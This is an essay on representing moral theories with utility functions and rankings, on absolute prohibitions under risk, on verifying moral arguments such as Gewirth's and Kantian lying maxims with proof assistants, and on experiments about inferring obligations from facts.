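The traditional view of promises violates agent neutrality. On that view, if Abe and Bert could each choose between the two outcomes in the table, Abe ought to choose the one in which Abe keeps his promise, and Bert ought to choose the one in which Bert keeps his. A theory that absolutely forbids violating anyone's rights allows dilemmas if a person can be in a situation where every available action violates someone's rights.

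Dominance is less familiar. Brown illustrates it with a theory on which an act is right if it produces at least 80% as much well-being as every alternative:

| Well-being produced by the three options | Right options |
|---|---|
| 120, 100, 80 | 120, 100 |
| 100, 80, 60 | 100, 80 |

The option worth 80 is wrong in the top row because it falls short of 96, which is 80% of 120. It is right in the bottom row, even though the option worth 100 is still available. No single ranking can reproduce both results, because it would have to place 100 above 80 in the top row and level with it in the bottom row.

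Any theory based on a single ranking meets the three conditions. To show that the conditions also guarantee a ranking, say that X is at least as good as Y if X is right when X and Y are the only options. The ranking is complete because there are no dilemmas, so at least one of the two must be right. To show that it is transitive, suppose X ranks no lower than Y, and Y no lower than Z, but X does rank lower than Z.

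1. In a choice between X and Z, X is wrong and Z is right. By dominance, X is also wrong when all three are available.
2. If Y were right when all three are available, dominance would make X wrong in a choice between X and Y. But X is right in that choice, so Y must be wrong when all three are available.
3. If Z were right when all three are available, dominance would make Y wrong in a choice between Y and Z. But Y is right in that choice, so Z must be wrong too.
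4. All three are therefore wrong, which is a dilemma. Since there are no dilemmas, X must be at least as good as Z after all.

By similar reasoning, the right worlds in a larger choice are always the highest ranked, and agent neutrality makes the ranking the same for everybody.

The argument about X, Y and Z involves only one person at a time, so a theory that violates only agent neutrality still gives each person a complete and transitive ranking. Brown considers describing these as a single ranking of pairs, each made up of a world and a person. We could then say that everyone ought to maximise the same thing, just as two runners both aim to win the race. He objects that the theory never compares Abe's pairs with Bert's, so many different rankings fit it equally well, and none has a special claim to be "the good". That is a fair objection to calling the theory consequentialist, but not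 to using utility functions, which already have no fixed unit or zero and include no comparison between people.

Everyday manners violate dominance too. Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, borrow an example from Sen in which a guest is offered cake and taking the biggest piece would be greedy. If there is a big, a medium and a small piece, she may take the medium or the small one. If there are only the medium and small pieces, she may take only the small one. So whether she may take the medium piece depends on whether the big one is also available.

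### Dilemmas and heroism

Some philosophers have tried to allow for moral dilemmas by relaxing the requirements on how outcomes are ranked. Martin Peterson suggests a cycle, in which act A's outcome ranks above B's, B's above C's, and C's above A's. Each act then has a better alternative, so all three are wrong, but no utility function can represent such a cycle.

Another idea is to leave gaps in the ranking, so that neither of two outcomes is at least as good as the other. If a right act must have an outcome at least as good as every alternative, both acts are then wrong. Brown replies that an option is among the best if nothing is better than it. Suppose he promises to show you one of the most impressive sights in Britain and takes you to Salisbury Cathedral. If Stonehenge is neither more impressive, less impressive, nor equally impressive, you can't complain that he broke his promise.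 This seems right, and it means that gaps in a ranking make more acts permissible.

Dreier and Brown both think theories that allow moral dilemmas are implausible anyway. Someone who has promised to be in two places at once may feel that whatever she does will be wrong. A utility function can represent both options as terrible, and it can rank apologising to whoever she lets down above not apologising. But it can't represent both options as wrong if "wrong" means that something better was available.

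Acts beyond the call of duty raise the opposite problem, because too many options are right. Suppose you have one aspirin and a severe headache, and a stranger has a mild one. You may take the aspirin or give it away. If a single score ranks either option higher, the other is wrong. A tie would permit both, but then giving the aspirin away would be no better than taking it, so the score wouldn't explain why people admire generosity.

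Theodore Sider's answer was to use two scores, one for everybody's well-being and one for everybody's except your own. An act is wrong only if some alternative does better on both. Taking the aspirin is best overall and giving it away is best for others, so you may do either. But the rule doesn't cover every case. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, you and two strangers are all in moderate pain. You have two tablets and would need both, while each stranger would need only one. Giving the tablets away does better on both scores, so Sider's rule would require it, but most people think you may keep your own medicine.

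Portmore describes a theory that changes the first of these scores by counting your own well-being ten times. If relief is worth 5 points to each person, the results are:

| Option | Total, with your own well-being counted ten times | Total for other people |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the tablets | 50 | 0 |
| Give them away | 10 | 10 |

Neither option loses on both scores, so both are right. The number ten is arbitrary. More seriously, Brown shows that rules of this kind violate dominance, so no single ranking can replace the two scores. The two scores leave the choice open, as the two utility functions for the egg and the album did, but here that is intended. Dietrich and List suggest adding a list of what a saint or hero would choose from among the permitted acts, to record which act is admirable without making it compulsory.

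### Motives and character

Virtue ethics seems to fit a utility function if an outcome covers everything that is true when someone acts, including her motive. We could give 10 points to telling the truth out of honesty, 6 to telling it for fear of getting caught, and 0 to lying.

But people don't usually choose their motives. A frightened witness can decide whether to tell the truth, but she can't decide to tell it out of honesty, so the 10 points aren't available to her. If she could take up honesty because it scores more, she would be telling the truth for the sake of the score. A virtue ethicist could reply that the 10 points matter over years, as a reason to become a more honest person. This helps when deciding how to bring up children or form habits, but it helps less when judging whether someone is honest, which we do after the fact, including for people who can no longer change.

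McElwee (2020), in *The Ambitions of Consequentialism*, argues that consequentialism is more plausible about acts than about motives or character, because many of our judgements about character concern what we have reason to feel, not what we have reason to do. Suppose a millionaire will give a fortune to charity if you come to admire a cruel man. A score on outcomes captures your excellent reason to try to admire the man, but not the fact that he still doesn't deserve admiration.

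We could also build the function by asking a virtuous person to compare outcomes and writing down her answers. If her answers were complete and transitive, and met the other conditions on choices under risk, a utility function could represent them. This function might be very useful to someone with less judgement. But it would depend on the virtuous person's understanding of honesty and kindness, and we would have to go back to her whenever a new kind of case came up.

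### Absolute prohibitions and risk

A strict deontologist holds that killing an innocent person is wrong whatever the benefits. If she knows what each act will lead to, a utility function can represent her view by assigning every outcome in which she kills an innocent person a lower utility than every outcome in which she doesn't. Debreu's theorem doesn't rule this out, because killings come in whole numbers. Representing her view becomes difficult when she is unsure what an act will lead to.

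*Consequentializing and Its Consequences* mentions that an absolute ban on lying can be translated by giving a person's own lies infinite disvalue. If we treat killing the same way, an act with a one-in-a-million chance of killing an innocent person comes out as bad as an act that is certain to kill one, because both have infinite expected disvalue. A deontologist surely doesn't think the two acts are equally bad.

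Jackson and Smith's *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006) raises the problem for absolute bans themselves, whether or not they are written as a utility function. In its example, a skier is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot him. The person with the gun doesn't know whether he is doing it on purpose or is unaware of the danger. Jackson and Smith assume that an absolutist would allow the shooting if he is attacking the ten people and forbid it if he is innocent. The absolutist then has to say how sure the person with the gun must be that he is attacking them before shooting is allowed.

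Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers the possible answers. If any chance of innocence rules out the shooting, the same standard rules out punishing anybody for a crime, since no court is completely certain of guilt. If the ban applies only when the skier is *certainly* innocent, it will almost never apply. The remaining option is to ban the shooting when the probability of innocence is above some threshold between these extremes.

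Say the limit is a 10% chance of innocence. Now suppose there are two skiers, each threatening a different ten people, and each has an 8% chance of being innocent, independently of the other. The absolutist may shoot either of them, whatever happens to the other one. But if she shoots both, the chance that at least one is innocent is:

1 − (0.92 × 0.92) = 0.154, or about 15%

That is over the limit, so shooting both is wrong. It is hard to believe that two acts can be wrong together when each is right whether or not she does the other. Huemer contrasts this with a bomb that an expert can defuse by cutting either of two wires, but that explodes if she cuts both. Whether she may cut the blue wire depends on whether she cuts the red one, because cutting one changes the effect of cutting the other. Shooting one skier does not change the effect of shooting the other.

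One reply is that the ban covers only harm a person intends, and that people know their own intentions. This might help with the case of a pilot who bombs a factory and foresees that civilians nearby may die, but it doesn't help with the skier. Whoever shoots the skier certainly intends to, and the doubt is about whether the skier is innocent.

An absolutist could instead apply the limit to the total risk from everything a person does, so that shooting one skier uses up most of her allowed risk. Huemer objects that the courts would then have to close. Even if each conviction has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of error, the chance of at least one error passes 10% at the 106th conviction. And if we count only the risks each person has taken herself, a juror who has served before would need stronger evidence than one who has not.

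In *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch offer a better reply. They argue that moral constraints protect individual people, not collections of people. Each skier has an 8% chance of being innocent. The 15% chance that at least one of them is innocent is not a chance that any individual has, so the absolutist may shoot both.

Huemer considers a view like this and thinks it leads somewhere worse. Suppose a soldier in a just war can end it in any of three ways, and the limit is again 10%:

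- He can shoot one man, who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent.
- He can bomb a building with 500 people in it. There is a 10% chance that they are all innocent and a 90% chance that they are all enemy fighters.
- He can let a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people.

Each person in the ten cities has only a 10% chance of dying, so shooting the one man is the only act that puts anybody over the limit. The limit therefore allows the soldier to destroy a city but not to shoot the man.

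The city example seems to confuse two probabilities. Each inhabitant has a 10% chance of being killed, but anyone killed is certain to be innocent. If the limit applies to the probability that the people a soldier deliberately kills are innocent, destroying the city is wrong and shooting the two skiers is still right. The building example is harder to answer, because the limit permits bombing the building, which kills 50 innocent people on average, but forbids shooting the man, which kills about 0.1 on average.

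Huemer prefers to give killing an innocent person a very large but finite weight, and multiply it by the probability that the person is innocent. Suppose the weight equals 50 deaths. An 8% chance of innocence then counts as 4 deaths, fewer than the ten the skier would cause, so shooting him is right. Shooting both skiers counts as 8 deaths and prevents 20, so that is right as well. Both quantities double with the second skier, so the paradox disappears. This is expected utility, and it suits a moderate deontologist. The philosopher Seth Lazar consequentializes his own duty-based theory because a score lets him work out what the theory implies when the facts are uncertain, though he doesn't think good outcomes make acts right.

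An absolutist can't accept a finite weight on killing. With a weight of 50, the surgeon may kill his healthy patient if the organs would save 51 people. The absolutist has to choose between a ban without exceptions and the conditions that make expected utility possible. Huemer's cases are a strong reason to give up the ban, but they don't prove that it should be given up, because someone could be more certain that the surgeon's act is wrong than that two right acts can't make a wrong one.

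### Does a score that covers everything explain anything?

In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973, with Bernard Williams), the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart warned against counting "the state of having just kept a promise" as a consequence. If it counted, a deontologist who thinks people should keep promises simply because they are promises would be a utilitarian, and the word "utilitarian" would no longer distinguish one moral view from another.

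Brown's theorem is a partial answer, because it shows that some theories do not fit any ranking of outcomes. But whether a theory fits depends on how we describe the outcomes. In the cake example, if "the medium piece when there was a bigger one" and "the medium piece when it was the biggest" are different outcomes, a ranking can put the small piece level with the first and above the second. Dietrich and List point out that we can keep dividing outcomes this way until none occurs in more than one choice, and then a ranking will fit any theory. Such a ranking would be useless, because it would only record which piece the guest should take today, and we would learn nothing about tomorrow's cake. The utility function that gave 1 to whatever a person does had the same defect. So a ranking is informative only to the extent that the same outcomes occur in different choices.

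Moral theories can also be rewritten in Kantian form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that we can "Kantianize" utilitarianism by taking Kant's idea that right acts show proper respect for humanity and adding that an act shows proper respect if and only if it maximises pleasure. This doesn't make Bentham a Kantian. Dreier concludes that theories with the same verdicts differ only in notation, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

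That seems too quick, because the theories give different explanations. E. F. Carritt and W. D. Ross held that breaking a promise is bad only because it is wrong. If so, we scored Abe's broken promise at −30 because he ought to keep it, and the score can't explain why he ought to. Portmore replies that our reasons to prefer an outcome explain our duties. To support this, he needs judgements about preferences that don't just repeat our judgements about duties, and some exist. For example, if a rescuer can save only one of two drowning groups, a mother may rightly hope he saves the smaller one because her child is in it, even though she admits that he ought to save the larger.

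But independent judgements can also disagree with the theory. Suppose a father ought to turn his daughter in to the police, but it also seems right for him to prefer the outcome in which he doesn't. Portmore would revise one judgement or the other until they agree, which is a respectable method but no longer guarantees the original theory's verdicts. A consequentializer who adjusts the ranking to fit every verdict can't use it to explain any of them, while one who gives the ranking an independent basis may lose some of the verdicts.

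Christopher Howard raises a related objection with a case in which the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. He says that killing the sixth person is wrong because of that person's value, not because you ought to prefer to avoid killing anyone yourself. Portmore can answer that the sixth person's value is what makes it right to prefer not to kill him. The person's value then still explains the duty, but a Kantian will wonder why the explanation needs the preference when the value could explain the duty directly.

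Dietrich and List propose keeping the reasons in the model. Their representation of a moral theory has two parts. One lists which properties of the options matter in a given choice, and the other determines which sets of properties outweigh which. If K is the choice, N(x, K) is the set of relevant properties that option x has in it, and ⊵ means "outweighs or ties with", then:

x is right in K if and only if N(x, K) ⊵ N(y, K) for every option y available in K

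They apply this to a case invented by Bernard Williams. A captain is about to kill ten innocent people, but offers to let nine go if Jim, a passer-by, kills the other one. For a simple consequentialist, the only relevant property is the number of deaths, and one death ranks above ten, so Jim should accept. A deontologist adds a second property, that the person choosing kills someone. Any set of properties without this one ranks above any set with it, so Jim should refuse. The model represents what the two disagree about as well as what each would have Jim do.

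The method can also make sense of verdicts that look incoherent. Many people would cure 10,000 people of a considerable impairment before one person of a fatal illness, and several billion people of a very slight impairment before the 10,000, but would save the one person's life before curing the slight impairment. That is a cycle. Dietrich and List break it by adding a property. An option is disrespectful if it costs somebody enormously more than any alternative would cost anyone else. Curing the slight impairment is disrespectful only when the dying person is the alternative. In their version the total benefits are 5,000 for the life, 10,000 for the considerable impairment and 15,000 for the slight one. If we subtract 20,000 for disrespect, each comparison comes out as people judge it:

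| Choice | Scores | Better option |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal illness or considerable impairment | 5,000 and 10,000 | Considerable impairment |
| Considerable or slight impairment | 10,000 and 15,000 | Slight impairment |
| Fatal illness or slight impairment | 5,000 and −5,000 | Fatal illness |

Numbers can represent a good deal of non-consequentialist morality, provided that they score the reasons for and against an option in a particular choice, not just its outcome. Unlike a bare ranking, this kind of model also distinguishes two people who avoid lying for different reasons. But we can't infer people's reasons from their verdicts alone. Dietrich and List compare this to science, where several theories may fit the same observations. To find out which reasons a person has, we would have to ask her, or think of a case where the possible reasons would lead to different verdicts.

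Their model can also be accused of triviality. If any property may count, even "being the medium piece in this particular choice", the model would again fit everything. They therefore restrict the list to properties that are natural or that people find significant. Schwarz, a philosopher who has discussed their work, observes that people care whether it would be polite to take a biscuit, and that politeness is not a property of the biscuit. Hardly anyone cares whether it was the third biscuit from the left. The formalism treats the two properties alike, so anyone using it must already know which could be a reason.

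## Moral arguments checked by computer

Someone who finds a step in a moral argument plausible may not notice that it needs another premise. A proof assistant is a program that checks whether every step follows from the stated premises by the rules of logic. Mathematicians use such programs to check long proofs, and some philosophers and computer scientists have used one of them, Isabelle/HOL, on ethics. (HOL stands for "higher-order logic", which can make statements about properties as well as things.)

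If someone typed in Ann's argument without the premise that people ought to do whatever they have promised, Isabelle could not verify the conclusion. A companion program called Nitpick could then produce a counter-model, a small imaginary situation in which Ann promised to return the book but it is false that she ought to.

### Gewirth's argument for rights

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth argued that anyone who acts at all must accept, on pain of contradicting herself, that every agent has a right to freedom and well-being. He thought he could show this without any moral premises. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2018), in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, reconstructed the argument in Isabelle/HOL. These are its main steps, as numbered by Gewirth's commentator Deryck Beyleveld:

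| Step | Claim |
|---|---|
| 1 | I act voluntarily for some purpose, which makes me an agent. |
| 2 | That purpose is good, in the sense that I value it. |
| 3 | I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose whatsoever. |
| 4 | So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods for me. |
| 5 | So I have a right to my freedom and well-being. |
| 13 | So every agent has a right to freedom and well-being. |

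If I have a right in this sense, other people have a duty not to interfere. Steps 1 to 4 are about what one person wants and needs, while step 5 is about what everyone else must do, so by Hume's Law a premise seems to be missing between steps 4 and 5.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller used José Carmo and Andrew Jones's logic of conditional obligation, which can handle cases like Chisholm's neighbours. Because the argument is in the first person, they combined this logic with David Kaplan's logic for words like "I" and "here". In Kaplan's logic, a sentence is valid if it is true whenever anyone says it. "I am here now" is valid, although the speaker could have been somewhere else.

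Gewirth's own premises turned out not to be enough, so Fuenmayor and Benzmüller added others:

| Premise | Source |
|---|---|
| If someone acts for a purpose, that purpose is good for her. | Gewirth |
| If a purpose is good for someone, whatever she needs to achieve it is good for her too. | Gewirth |
| Everyone needs freedom and well-being for every purpose. | Gewirth |
| Being an agent is essential to anyone who is one, so an agent counts as an agent from everybody's point of view. | Added |
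| Anyone could have freedom and well-being, and anyone could lack them. | Added |
| If something is possible and is necessarily good for someone, it ought to be the case. | Added |
| If something ought to be the case, it ought to be possible. | Added, but close to Gewirth's own words |
| Something is impossible in the actual circumstances if and only if somebody is interfering with it. | Added |

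The proof can now get from step 4 to step 5:

1. My freedom and well-being are necessarily good for me, so it ought to be the case that I have them.
2. So it ought to be possible for me to have them.
3. So it ought to be the case that nobody interferes with them.
4. By definition, that means I have a right to them.

None of these steps depends on who "I" am, so every agent can go through them. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller conclude that Gewirth was right that the generalisation in step 13 needs no further moral principle, provided we accept Kaplan's kind of validity. Their first version showed that each agent must claim the right for herself. In April 2019 they added a proof that each agent must also accept everyone else's right.

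Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019) report in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* that a standard laptop can verify the whole proof in under a second. Nitpick also found a model in which all the premises are true, so they don't contradict one another. The model contains two possible worlds and only one person, so it is no evidence that the premises are true of a world like ours.

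### Whether the premises are true

Isabelle has verified that Gewirth's conclusion follows from these eight premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise, as with Harsanyi's theorem. Isabelle can't help decide which premises to accept, since it could also check a proof from the opposite premises. Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, accept this limit for their own system, which reasons from whatever ethical theory its designers choose. Its recommendations are correct only relative to that theory.

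The main moral premise is that whatever is possible and necessarily good for someone ought to be the case. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller say it is the weakest premise they have found that makes the argument valid. They describe the resulting obligation as instrumental, meaning that I ought to pursue my freedom because I need it. But the formula means only that something ought to be the case, and doesn't specify who has the duty or what kind of "ought" it is. Two lines later, the same symbol is used for everyone else's moral duty to leave me alone. An egoist would agree that he has reason to protect his own freedom but deny that anyone else has a reason to respect it. He would say that the proof uses "ought" in two senses, and that a program with only one symbol for both can't detect this.

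The premise about interference also has strange consequences. It implies that if an incurable disease makes well-being impossible for someone, somebody is interfering with her well-being. Because the premise covers every statement, it also implies that somebody is interfering with two and two making five. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller tried a weaker version that used Kaplan's kind of validity, but their programs could neither prove the argument nor find a counter-model. It therefore remains open whether Gewirth needs the stronger version.

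Still, the added premises are useful, because a critic who felt that something went wrong between steps 4 and 5 can now point to one of them and say why it is false.

### A maxim about lying

Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, used Carmo and Jones's logic to formalise a rule of Kant's. In Christine Korsgaard's interpretation, the rule forbids acting on a maxim that would defeat its own purpose if everyone acted on it. A maxim has three parts (C, A, G), and means "in circumstances C, do act A for goal G". For example, someone who is short of cash (C) might falsely promise to pay back a loan (A) so as to get money easily (G). Singh then needs four more statements:

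- A person wills a maxim if she does A in every possible world where C holds.
- A maxim is effective for her if G is achieved when she wills the maxim, and not otherwise.
- A maxim is not universalizable if it is ineffective when everyone wills it.
- A well-formed maxim that is not universalizable is prohibited.

The last of these is Kant's rule. Nitpick showed that it doesn't follow from the logic alone, so Singh added it as an axiom.

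To get a verdict on lying, the user also has to supply a definition and a fact about people. By definition, a maxim of lying is one of knowingly saying something false for a goal that requires someone to believe it. The fact is that if everyone utters a particular falsehood, nobody will believe it. The intended argument is then:

1. If everyone wills the maxim, everyone utters the falsehood.
2. So nobody believes it, and the goal is not achieved.
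3. So the maxim is not universalizable.
4. So lying is prohibited.

Isabelle accepted a proof that lying is prohibited, but the published proof doesn't follow this argument. It uses only the assumptions that the maxim is well-formed and that its circumstances hold, not the definition of lying or the fact about belief. The same steps would therefore prove that any other well-formed maxim, such as one about helping a neighbour, is prohibited.

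The definition of "well-formed" seems to cause the trouble. Singh introduced it after discovering that Kant's rule led to a contradiction when applied to maxims like "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast", whose circumstances already include the act and the goal. To exclude such maxims, the definition requires "if C, then A" and "if C, then G" to be false in every possible world. But in ordinary logic an "if" statement is false only when its first half is true and its second half is false, so for a well-formed maxim the circumstances always hold, nobody ever does the act, and the goal is never achieved. The statement "If everyone wills the maxim, it is ineffective" is then true because nobody wills the maxim.

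Singh also proves that joking is permissible, on the grounds that a joke doesn't need anyone to believe it. But the lines that prohibit lying seem to prohibit joking too. Isabelle can't detect any of this, because each line follows from the ones it cites. A person has to compare the formal definition with what Kant or Korsgaard meant.

The right tests can help with that comparison. Singh's system passed all eight tests that Singh devised, while the logic without Kant's rule passed none. But three of the tests check only whether the system prohibits certain kinds of act, so a system that prohibited every well-formed maxim would also pass them.

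Even with a better definition, the user would have to decide which circumstances belong in the maxim. The maxim "I will lie for money if my name is John Doe" could pass Kant's test, because few people have that name. Singh acknowledges that somebody has to rule out the name as morally irrelevant, and that the system can't.

### Leaving the facts to evidence

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, start from a similar Kantian principle but keep it apart from the facts. Suppose someone steals a watch from a shop because she wants it and can get away with it. Their principle says that she acts wrongly unless she can rationally believe the following "test proposition":

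It is possible that everyone steals any shop item they want and can get away with stealing, while she still wants this one, can still get away with stealing it, and does so.

Shops would respond to widespread theft by installing better security, so she can't rationally believe this, and the theft is wrong. We could ask shop owners how they would respond. Similarly, an ambulance driver who uses the siren on every trip to arrive sooner has to ask whether the siren would still work if all ambulance drivers did the same. If other drivers would start to ignore sirens, the practice is wrong.

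This division of labour respects Hume's Law. The principle supplies the "ought", and a survey can only show whether its condition is met. Kim and colleagues use logical notation to state their principles exactly, but they don't define a deductive system, so a proof assistant couldn't check their reasoning as it stands. They do make it easier to see which claims need evidence. Singh's assumption that nobody believes a falsehood everyone utters is also a claim about people, but it appears in the proof as just another premise.

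### Arguments written by language models

Writing a moral argument for Isabelle takes expertise, and researchers have begun to use AI for it. In *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026) tested two older language models, GPT-4o and one from DeepSeek, on 103 short arguments. Just under half of the arguments used patterns of reasoning typical of bioethics. In one, a patient whose high fever has left him severely confused refuses a simple, life-saving treatment. The premises are that you should respect people's autonomy and that promoting their well-being is good. The conclusion is that you ought to treat him, and the explanation is that his refusal doesn't count as an autonomous decision.

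The language model translated each argument into formulas, and Isabelle tried to prove the conclusion. If the proof failed, the model received the point of failure, revised the explanation and tried again, up to three times. The best combination, GPT-4o with standard deontic logic, produced a valid argument in 80 of the 103 cases.

This method is useful for finding gaps, but it changes the explanation while keeping the conclusion fixed. A model allowed to keep adding premises until the conclusion follows could presumably also derive the conclusion that you ought to leave the patient alone. The 80 successes show that the models could often find sufficient premises, which is much easier than finding true ones.

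AI has also contributed to formal work in metaphysics. *Proofs Without Nominals* (2026) concerns Kurt Gödel's argument for the existence of God, which relies on a notion of "positive" properties that Gödel meant partly in a moral sense. Its author worked with Anthropic's Claude to develop the proofs for Lean, another proof assistant, and checked every theorem in both Lean and Isabelle. The author had to correct the paper's program for analysing the proofs several times, often because an outside reader spotted a problem. *Bennett's Conjecture in Lean 4* (2026) formalises the first part of Spinoza's *Ethics*, which is about God and substance despite the book's title, and uses counter-models to show that some conclusions can't be derived from given axioms.

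### Whether the choice of logic decides the question

Standard deontic logic helped the language models partly because it includes the principle that whatever is obligatory is permitted, which the models had to add as a premise in a logic without it. The principle rules out conflicting duties, because "permitted" in this logic means that the opposite isn't obligatory. This is easy to miss in ordinary cases, such as a student who is obliged to submit an assignment and is therefore permitted to. In this way, choosing a logic can settle a moral question before anyone states a moral premise. Standard deontic logic excludes the view that a person who has promised to be in two places at once has two real duties.

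Christoph Benzmüller and his colleagues reply that nobody has to settle on one logic. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) presents LogiKEy, a framework in which the user defines a deontic logic inside Isabelle's higher-order logic and then builds a moral theory on it. "It ought to be that p" becomes an ordinary statement about possible worlds, so the same programs can search for proofs and counter-models whatever deontic logic the user picks. In *First Experiments with a Flexible Infrastructure for Normative Reasoning* (2018), switching a small example from one deontic logic to another required changing only one import.

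Benzmüller, Kirchner and Pasetto (2026), in *Many Logics, One Methodology*, add that a fixed logic hides its assumptions from its users. Some mathematical libraries stipulate that 1/0 = 0 because this simplifies proofs, so in those libraries it is a theorem that something equals 1/0. A philosopher would be wrong to take that theorem for a discovery about numbers, and someone who used standard deontic logic to "prove" that there are no moral dilemmas could make the same mistake.

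A program can also test the logics themselves, which is part of what researchers call computational meta-ethics. We might require that a logic not prove "whatever is the case ought to be the case". The first system of deontic logic, which Ernst Mally published in 1926, fails this test. A theorem prover can find such failures, and a model finder can show that a better logic avoids them. But people have to choose the requirements, and someone who believes in moral dilemmas would not require that duties never conflict.

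Derek Parfit's mere addition paradox shows what comparing logics can and can't do. In population A, everyone has an excellent life. Population A+ adds to A some people whose lives are worth living but less good. Population B is the same size as A+, and everyone in it is equally well off, above the average in A+ but below the level in A. Many people judge that A+ is no worse than A, that B is better than A+, and that A is better than B. If "better than" is transitive, the last two judgements imply that A is better than A+, which contradicts the first.

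*Normative Conditional Reasoning as a Fragment of HOL* (2023) applies an Isabelle encoding of conditional obligation to this paradox and considers weaker conditions than transitivity. A condition that forbids only cycles would allow all three judgements, because they don't include the claim that A+ is *better* than A. However, no utility function could represent them. A proof assistant can confirm that the judgements are consistent under the weaker condition and inconsistent under transitivity, but it can't settle whether "better than" is transitive, because that is a question about goodness.

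## Experiments on how people reason from facts to obligations

People infer obligations from facts without noticing that a premise is missing. If they hear that Sue is going on safari and that some pills will lower her risk of malaria, they tend to conclude that she should take the pills, although neither statement contains a "should". A proof assistant can't reach that conclusion until somebody supplies the missing premise.

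### From "will" to "should"

Elqayam, Wilkinson and colleagues (2017), in *Utilitarian Moral Judgment Exclusively Coheres with Inference from Is to Ought*, call this step "deontic introduction", because it introduces an ought into the conclusion. Their theory, which they first published in 2015, divides it into four smaller inferences that people mostly make without putting them into words:

1. The outcome is good or bad. It would be good for Sue to avoid malaria.
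2. The act causes the outcome. Taking the pills will protect her.
3. The value passes from the outcome to the act. Taking the pills is good.
4. The value turns into an ought. Sue should take the pills.

This is much the same backward movement that Yudkowsky described, from the child who should live to the button that someone should press. The psychological theory adds predictions about when people will withdraw the conclusion:

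| New information | Inference it blocks |
|---|---|
| The act won't work. The pills are fakes made of sugar. | 2 |
| Something else would work just as well. | 2 |
| The act also has a bad outcome. | 3 |
| A rule forbids the act. | 4 |

In the earlier experiments, each kind of information made people less willing to say what someone should do. Deontic introduction is therefore defeasible, like Horty's default rules.

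None of this conflicts with Hume's Law. The first inference brings in a value, and the fourth relies on something like the rule that people should do what is good, other things being equal. A logician would write both down as premises. The theory explains why people so easily overlook the gap between "is" and "ought".

### Scurvy in a religious sect

The 2017 paper tested whether people use deontic introduction when they judge an act by its consequences but not when they judge it by a duty. In one of its stories, an anthropologist called Ben works with a religious sect whose beliefs severely limit how much fruit and vegetables its members eat. Many of them have scurvy. If Ben gets them to eat more of these foods, he will save them from scurvy but go against their religion.

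Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly various conclusions followed from the story. Some conclusions were about the utilitarian act ("Ben should get the sect members to eat more fruit and vegetables") and some were about the duty ("Ben should respect the religious beliefs of the sect members"). Each came in six versions, with "must", "must not", "should", "should not", "may" and "need not". Participants also rated how morally right each act was. They did this for three stories.

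In the first experiment, which had 95 participants after exclusions, some people also read that the sect members had a life-threatening allergy to fruit and vegetables, while others read that a professional code requires anthropologists to respect their informants' beliefs. The second experiment, with 188 participants, kept the code and replaced the allergy with facts about causes. In one version, the sect's staple shellfish stops the body from absorbing vitamin C. In another, Ben could recommend beef liver, which contains plenty of vitamin C and which the religion allows.

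These facts generally lowered people's ratings of the utilitarian act and of the conclusion that Ben should do it, but mostly didn't change their ratings of the duty. The table gives the size of this difference as partial eta squared, which is the variation an effect explains divided by the sum of that variation and the variation left unexplained. Elqayam and colleagues call 0.101 a strong effect and 0.047 a moderate one.

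| Added fact | Ratings of moral rightness | Ratings of what follows |
|---|---|---|
| Bad outcome (first experiment) | 0.101 | 0.153 |
| Rule against the act (first experiment) | 0.040 | 0.101 |
| Weaker causal link (second experiment) | 0.047 | 0.062 |
| Rule against the act (second experiment) | 0.065 | 0.195 |

The 0.040 just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The groups were also small, with 18 to 34 people each, and there were only three stories.

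Elqayam and colleagues conclude that deontic introduction is almost exclusively associated with utilitarian judgement. This seems too strong, because the allergy, the shellfish and the liver all affect Ben's reason for changing the sect's diet, but none of them removes his reason for respecting its beliefs. If participants had learned that the sect gave up its dietary rules years ago, they would presumably have stopped saying that Ben should respect them. That would also be an inference from a fact to an ought, based on a rule about respect rather than a valued outcome. One fact did affect judgements about the duty in the second experiment, where people who read about the professional code rated respecting the sect's beliefs as more right than people who didn't.

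The ratings also look inconsistent. The allergy made people readier to conclude that Ben must not get the sect to eat fruit, but no readier to conclude that he must respect its beliefs. Elqayam and colleagues treat the two acts as opposites, so they see this as a bias caused by which act the question mentions. It would be a mistake in standard deontic logic, where a duty not to do one thing is the same as a duty to do its opposite. But the participants may not have thought of the acts as opposites. Ben could tell the sect members what is causing their scurvy, leave the decision to them, and respect their beliefs throughout.

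### Principles that people follow but can't state

If people derive their verdicts from principles, perhaps they can say which ones. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, tested this with pairs of stories that differed in a single respect. In four of the stories, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people on a railway track:

- Frank pushes a man off a footbridge so that his body will slow the boxcar.
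- Evan pulls a lever that drops the man off the footbridge, for the same purpose.
- Jeff doesn't pull a lever that would stop the man from falling, also for the same purpose.
- Dennis pulls a lever that diverts the boxcar onto a side track. As a side effect, the lever drops a man onto that track, where the boxcar hits him.

Frank touches his victim and Evan doesn't. Evan acts, while Jeff lets something happen. Evan uses the man's death to save the five, while Dennis only foresees that the man will die. According to the doctrine of double effect, which many philosophers accept, this last difference matters because harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect.

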